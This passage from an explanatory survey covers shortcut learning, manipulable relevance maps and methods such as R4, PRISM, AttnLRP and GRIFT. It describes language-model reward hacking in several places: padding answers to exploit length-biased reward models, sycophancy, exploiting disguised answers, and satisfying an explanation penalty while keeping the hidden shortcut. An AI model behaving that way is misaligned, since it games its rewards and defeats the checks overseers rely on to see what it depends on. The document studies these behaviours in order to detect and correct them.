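Images offer far more room for this. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. Training determines a network's output on realistic images, but not how the output changes when pixel values shift in an unrealistic direction. Most directions are unrealistic, and gradient maps depend heavily on them. The paper proves that for any classifier there is another with identical outputs on the data and almost any gradient map one chooses. If the data vary in d independent ways and each input has D numbers, the average squared error in copying the chosen map is at most d/D, with map scores scaled between −0.5 and 0.5. The proof extends to LRP with the ε-rule.

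Changing the image instead of the network can have a similar effect. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made a barely visible change to a picture of a dog that turned its relevance map into that of a cat, while the network's output stayed almost the same. This worked for all six explanation methods they tried, including LRP. They trace the problem to ReLU units, which create sharp bends in a network's output where the gradient can change direction abruptly. Replacing ReLU with a smoother function when calculating the maps made them much harder to manipulate.

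A right-reason penalty is meant to remove a shortcut, not hide it, but it has the same form as Heo and colleagues' loss. Training can reduce the penalty either by making the model abandon the cue or by changing only the gradient. Suppose a cue s is always 1 or −1 in training and contributes (3s − s³)/2 to the output. The contribution equals s at both values, so the model relies on the cue fully. The gradient is (3 − 3s²)/2, which is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero too. A milder version of this may have happened in Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments, where the maps improved much more than the accuracy did.

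### Training for robust maps

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, respond by penalising the gradient around each training example as well as at the example itself. Their method is called R4, short for "robustly right for the right reasons", and its loss is

L = classification loss + λ · max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

The mask m marks the irrelevant inputs, ⊙ multiplies element by element, and ξ is a change of limited size to those inputs. The penalty is the largest gradient with respect to the irrelevant inputs within ε of their actual values.

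In the example with the cue s, setting ε to 0.5 extends the penalty to s = 0.5, where the gradient is 1.125, so the model can no longer avoid the penalty. If ε is large enough to cover the whole range from −1 to 1 and the gradient never exceeds 0.01 in magnitude, reversing the cue can change the output by at most 0.02. A small penalty then limits the cue's effect on behaviour as well as its relevance in the map.

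Finding the true maximum is impractical for a large network. One version of R4 tries random changes and another searches for bad ones, and both can miss the worst case. A third version, Cert-R4, calculates an upper limit by tracking the range of values that each neuron could take. This limit is guaranteed to hold but overestimates the maximum, and the researchers report no results for Cert-R4 on their text dataset or their ImageNet task.

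Ghitu and colleagues report that R4 made 20% fewer misclassifications than the best earlier methods, but the gain varied widely between tests. On digits with a grey patch in the corner, the best version of R4 had an average error of 3.0%, compared with 6.7% for the best alternative, a reduction of 55%. On photographs of skin lesions, the best version had an average error of 12.7%, compared with 13.8% for the best alternative, a reduction of 8%. Cert-R4 also needed few masks. On the digits, its worst-group accuracy hardly changed until the researchers had removed all the masks.

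On the skin lesions, the ordinary right-reason penalty also made the classifier insensitive to unmasked areas as well as masked ones, and average group accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. R4 avoided this, with an average of at least 85%.

R4 makes it harder for a model to keep using a marked cue unnoticed, but it does nothing about unmarked cues. In the three-input model, applying R4 to s would still leave c and t with one half each.

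### When a correction should last

The surest protection against the Whac-a-Mole effect is to cover every cue the model could use. Under Alavi's theory, covering only some of them can be enough, because the core feature only has to outweigh the cues that remain. But developers can't measure the salience of a cue they haven't found, so they can't know how much they can safely leave uncovered.

The model also has to be able to learn the core feature. Alavi's cat and dog network, trained from scratch on pictures with strong cues, had barely learned to recognise the animals. Retraining only its last layer on edited pictures gave 19.0% worst-group accuracy, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. For the bird classifier, which started from a pretrained network, retraining the last layer was nearly enough (95.7%, compared with 98.2%). If the core feature is hard to learn, a lasting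 correction will also lower the score on ordinary data, because the cues helped there.

Finally, developers should test the correction by changing the cues rather than by inspecting the type of map they penalised. They should reverse cues singly and in combination, including cues the correction did not target, and record how much the output changes. With eight cues that all indicated the same answer, reversing one seldom changed the cat and dog network's decision, because the other seven outweighed it. Counting changed decisions revealed no shortcut in three of five runs, while measuring the size of the change revealed all eight cues. For an agent, the equivalent is to compare action values or action probabilities as well as the chosen action.

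All the experiments in this section used classifiers or other supervised models. No published experiment seems to have tested whether penalising one cue makes a reinforcement learning agent rely more on another, or whether an agent can satisfy a relevance penalty without changing its behaviour. There are hints that agents can shift to another cue. Blacking out the background in Riverraid led agents to rely on a memorised course, and SCoBots lost a fifth of their performance on average in altered games, even though their inputs were easy to inspect.

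Agents could also behave differently from classifiers because a corrected agent visits new states. There, a previously harmless cue might start to mislead the agent, or experience might expose a shortcut that the original agent had no reason to abandon.

Pong would be a good place to test this because researchers have already found two shortcut cues there. Agents trained by reinforcement learning followed the opponent's paddle, and a cloned policy relied on the score display. Researchers could train agents with a penalty on neither cue, one of them, or both, using several random seeds for each condition. They could then alter the cues separately and together. If agents penalised only for using the paddle were more sensitive to the score display than unpenalised agents, the shortcut would have moved.

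## What changes when the agent is a language model?

Developers can train a language model by reinforcement learning in much the same way as an agent that plays Pong. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its state is the text so far and its action is the next token. The reward usually arrives only when the response is complete. For some tasks, a program provides the reward by checking the answer to a maths problem or running the model's code. For others, it comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's judgements of earlier responses.

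A spurious cue in text can be a tag, a phrase or a formatting instruction. It can also be a property of a whole response, such as its length or tone, which masking individual words can't isolate. But intervention tests are often easier with text than in Atari games, because a researcher can delete a tag and still have an ordinary prompt.

### Tags that trigger a web search

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted cues in the prompts of an agent that could search the web or run Python code. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its training set contained 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 maths problems, for which Python is useful.

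In each training run, the researchers added one cue to every question of one kind. Three of the cues suggested search: a label resembling an entry in a web index, a "reference" tag, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in search-based systems. Three others, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, suggested code. None of the cues affected which tool a question needed.

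The researchers then gave the agent the same maths questions with and without the cue and recorded how often it searched. The questions came from DeepMath, which was also the source of the training problems, and from GSM8K, a separate set of maths problems. The table shows the results for agents that had seen the search cues on factual questions.

| Cue | Search rate on DeepMath, without cue → with cue | Search rate on GSM8K, without cue → with cue |
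|---|---|---|
| Answer-tag instruction | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |
| Web index label | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| Reference tag | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |

When the training data contained no cue, adding one in the test raised the search rate by at most 1.8 percentage points.

Accuracy did not always reveal the problem, because an agent can run a pointless search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. With the web index label, the share of GSM8K problems on which the agent searched was 39 percentage points higher, but accuracy was only 1.4 points lower (83.0% versus 84.4%). The answer-tag instruction lowered GSM8K accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

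Yang and colleagues also varied how often the answer-tag instruction accompanied a factual question in training. When it always did, the instruction raised the search rate on DeepMath by 21.7 points. The increase was 12.1 points at a correlation of 90%, 11.7 at 80%, and zero at 70%. At 60% and 50%, it was 1.4 and 2.1 points, about the same as with no cue in training. Each figure comes from a single run of only 30 training steps, so the correlation needed to produce the effect could well differ for other cues or longer training.

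### Why a more skilful agent may be more vulnerable

The code cues had no comparable effect. After training that paired them with maths problems, they hardly changed how often the agent used Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues link this to what the agent had learned. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%.

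The training algorithm may explain this. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) generates several responses to each prompt, eight in this study, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose four responses use search and three of them are right, while only one of the four without search is right. The average reward is 0.5. The responses with search score 0.25 above it on average and the others 0.25 below, so the agent becomes more likely to search in response to that prompt and any tag it contains. If two out of four had been right in both cases, training would have favoured neither choice. Training therefore does little to link a tag to Python when using Python doesn't benefit the agent.

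Skill with a tool was not enough to create a shortcut to it. When the researchers put the code cues on factual questions instead, the agent learned to search well, but the cues raised its search rate on maths problems by at most 3.5 points. Search cues on maths problems produced no shortcut to Python either. A cue seems to work best when its meaning already suggests the tool.

The evidence about skill comes from only two tasks, one that the agent learned and one that it did not, and these tasks also differ in other ways. Training the agent until it also improved at maths, and testing for the shortcut during that training, would give more convincing evidence.

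### Rewarding only necessary tool use

To correct the shortcut, Yang and colleagues changed the reward. A right answer still earned 1 point, but the agent lost 0.5 for every tool call that another language model, GPT-5 Nano, classified as unnecessary. After this training, the cues changed the search rate on maths problems by at most 0.3 percentage points. Accuracy with the cues present also rose, for example from 81.6% to 91.8% on GSM8K with the answer-tag instruction.

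These results cover only maths problems, where the agent did not need to search. An agent that stopped searching altogether would have the same search rates, so the test should also include factual questions. If the judge wrongly labels a search unnecessary, that search must raise the chance of a right answer by more than 50 percentage points to outweigh the penalty.

Yang and colleagues detected and corrected the shortcut without relevance maps. They showed that the agent relied on the cue by adding and removing it, and they corrected the agent by using the reward to penalise its actions. Developers who use such a reward don't have to identify the cue, whereas a right-reason penalty requires them to. But the reward can only discourage shortcuts that lead to recognisably needless actions, and following the opponent's paddle in Pong doesn't lead to any.

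### Shortcuts in the reward model

A reward model can also learn shortcuts. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. It gives each response a score r and predicts that people prefer the first response to the second with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the preferred responses in the training data tend to be longer or to agree with the user, the reward model can learn to reward length or agreement. The agent then amplifies this preference, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

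Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points per 100 words to a score for quality. A 100-word answer with a quality of 3 gets 3.5, while a padded 400-word version with a quality of 2.5 gets 4.5, so the agent learns to pad its answers. The reward model's reliance on length, a spurious cue, gives the agent a loophole, because padding does earn more reward. Developers therefore have to correct the reward model.

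Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose a method called PRISM that targets several such cues at once. They first measure the suspected cues in every response. Simple rules measure length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o scores properties such as sycophancy and tone from 0 to 10. The training loss is

L = −mean log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σⱼ correlation(r, cue j)²

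K is close to 1 when the two responses are alike on all the measured cues and close to 0 when they are very different. Subtracting K gives more weight in training to pairs whose responses are similar on these cues. At the highest setting in the study (λ₁ = 0.1), a pair with equal scores gets only about 5% more weight if the responses match on every cue than if they differ greatly. The last term penalises any correlation between the reward and a cue within a batch of training examples.

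Ye and colleagues used PRISM to train a reward model with 8 billion parameters on about 800,000 comparisons. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better response, PRISM scored 87.8%, compared with 87.0% for the best earlier method of similar size and 84.7% for ordinary training. On RM-Bench, which contains subtler differences in content and style, PRISM averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the next best model. But it was right on only 46.9% of the hardest RM-Bench comparisons. This is worse than guessing, so something in those comparisons probably still misled it.

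The reward from an ordinary model correlated strongly with length and noticeably with tone and sycophancy, while PRISM's correlations were close to zero. This is weaker evidence than an intervention test would be, because a reward model that scores thoroughness and ignores length will still tend to score longer answers higher. Penalising that correlation could make the model give thoroughness too little weight. The measured properties also include helpfulness, which a reward model should reward.

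Ye and colleagues also tested whether correcting the reward model improved the agent's responses. They used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses and to label pairs of responses for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on such pairs without generating new responses during training. PRISM led to higher win rates against GPT-4 than the other reward models did, with responses of moderate length. Neither test used online reinforcement learning, which gives an agent more opportunity to find any remaining flaws in the reward model.

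PRISM covers only the cues that its developers list, so reliance could shift to unlisted cues. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates causal from non-causal features inside the reward model, and reports that the resulting reward hardly varies with answer length. Changing a reward can also cause new problems. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) splits the reward into components to reduce sycophancy, but an early version of its agent drifted towards very short answers. These all earned similarly low rewards, which left GRPO with no differences to learn from. The researchers had to set the reward to zero for answers under 60 words.

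### Adapting LRP to transformers

In principle, LRP could show which words in a prompt led to a search, or which words in a response earned a high reward. But most language models are transformers, and the basic LRP rule does not suit them because it divides relevance among inputs that the network multiplies by fixed weights. In a transformer's attention layers, the weights depend on the input. The network calculates a score for each token, converts the scores into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to average the tokens' values.

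*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives new rules for these operations. Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 2 and 7. The output is 0.8·2 + 0.2·7 = 1.6 + 1.4 = 3. AttnLRP splits each product equally between its weight and its value, so the two weights receive 0.8 and 0.7, as do the two values.

The relevance of the weights then has to pass back through softmax to the scores. If xᵢ is a score, sᵢ the resulting weight and Rᵢ the weight's relevance, the score receives

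xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ)

Scores of 1.39 and 0 produce the weights in the example. The first score receives relevance of 1.39 · (0.8 − 0.8 · 1.5), or about −0.55, and the second receives 0. The first score's relevance is negative because more attention to the first token would mean less to the second, whose value is higher. The remaining relevance goes to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that softmax produces equal weights even when every score is zero, so part of its output does not come from the input.

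Transformers also rescale their activations at many points by dividing them by a measure of their spread. Applying the same approach directly would lose about 99% of the relevance at these points, so AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes the relevance through unchanged.

Two tests of the maps removed tokens in order of relevance, one starting with the most relevant and the other with the least relevant. A good map produces a large gap between the two results. For next-word prediction with LLaMA 2-7B, the gap was 10.93 for AttnLRP, 9.79 for the best method based on attention, 7.85 for an earlier version of LRP and 4.05 for integrated gradients. Like LRP in other networks, AttnLRP is much faster than perturbation. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing LRP methods for transformers ignore the part of the network that encodes each token's position, so they violate conservation and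 miss relevance that depends on where a word appears.

### Finding cues in text

Attribution methods have had some success with planted cues in text. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), researchers added actors' names to film reviews so that the names indicated whether a review was positive. Interventions inside the network showed that certain attention heads in the later layers detected the names and changed the prediction. An attribution method built on those heads separated the shortcuts from other words better than standard methods did. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) uses attribution to measure how much appeals to authority in a prompt influence the answer, then adjusts the model's activations to reduce sycophancy.

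The results for reward models are less encouraging. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing these models, tested whether the components with the highest attribution scores also mattered most when researchers intervened on them. In the two reward models tested, attribution did not predict causal importance.

### Using attribution during training

No published study seems to have trained a language model by reinforcement learning with a penalty on the relevance of a marked cue. The closest work uses interventions or a different kind of gradient.

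Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, told language models not to use certain information in the prompt, such as the solution to a maths problem or a gender stereotype about a profession. They then replaced that information and checked whether the answer changed, which is an intervention test, though they call it causal attribution. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the response saying that the model had used the information, so that the reward model's score could reflect this.

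With an ordinary reward model, DPO increased the share of answers that relied on a stereotype without admitting it from 13.7% to 20.8%. With the added sentence, the share was 10.7% or 12.3%, depending on the rule for when to add it. The maths results were much less clear, at 27.2% with the ordinary reward model and 28.3% or 23.6% with the added sentence.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, studied a model trained on maths prompts that contained the right answer disguised as a problem number. For each response, their method (GRIFT) calculates how training on it would change some of the network's parameters. It then sorts the responses into two clusters, and a language model inspects 16 examples from each to decide which cluster contains the shortcut. This resembles SpRAy, but GRIFT's gradients concern the network's parameters,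 so they do not show which words in the prompt led to the shortcut.

The researchers stopped reinforcement learning early, removed the suspect responses and trained the model on the rest. Its accuracy without help from the disguised answers rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% when they selected responses at random. Continuing the original training lowered accuracy to 5.7%, and a model that had never seen the disguised answers reached 48.4%. GRIFT became less reliable once more than 90% of responses used the shortcut, because the clustering favours groups of similar size, so developers need to apply it before the shortcut becomes that common.

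Other studies use attribution within reinforcement learning for a different purpose, which is to reward individual tokens. *Grad2Reward* (2026) measures how much each token in a response contributed to a judge's verdict and divides the reward accordingly. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) and *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) also turn attribution scores into token rewards. This gives the agent more detailed feedback than a single score at the end. It could also strengthen a shortcut, because if the judge favours flattery, the flattering words would probably receive the largest share of the reward.
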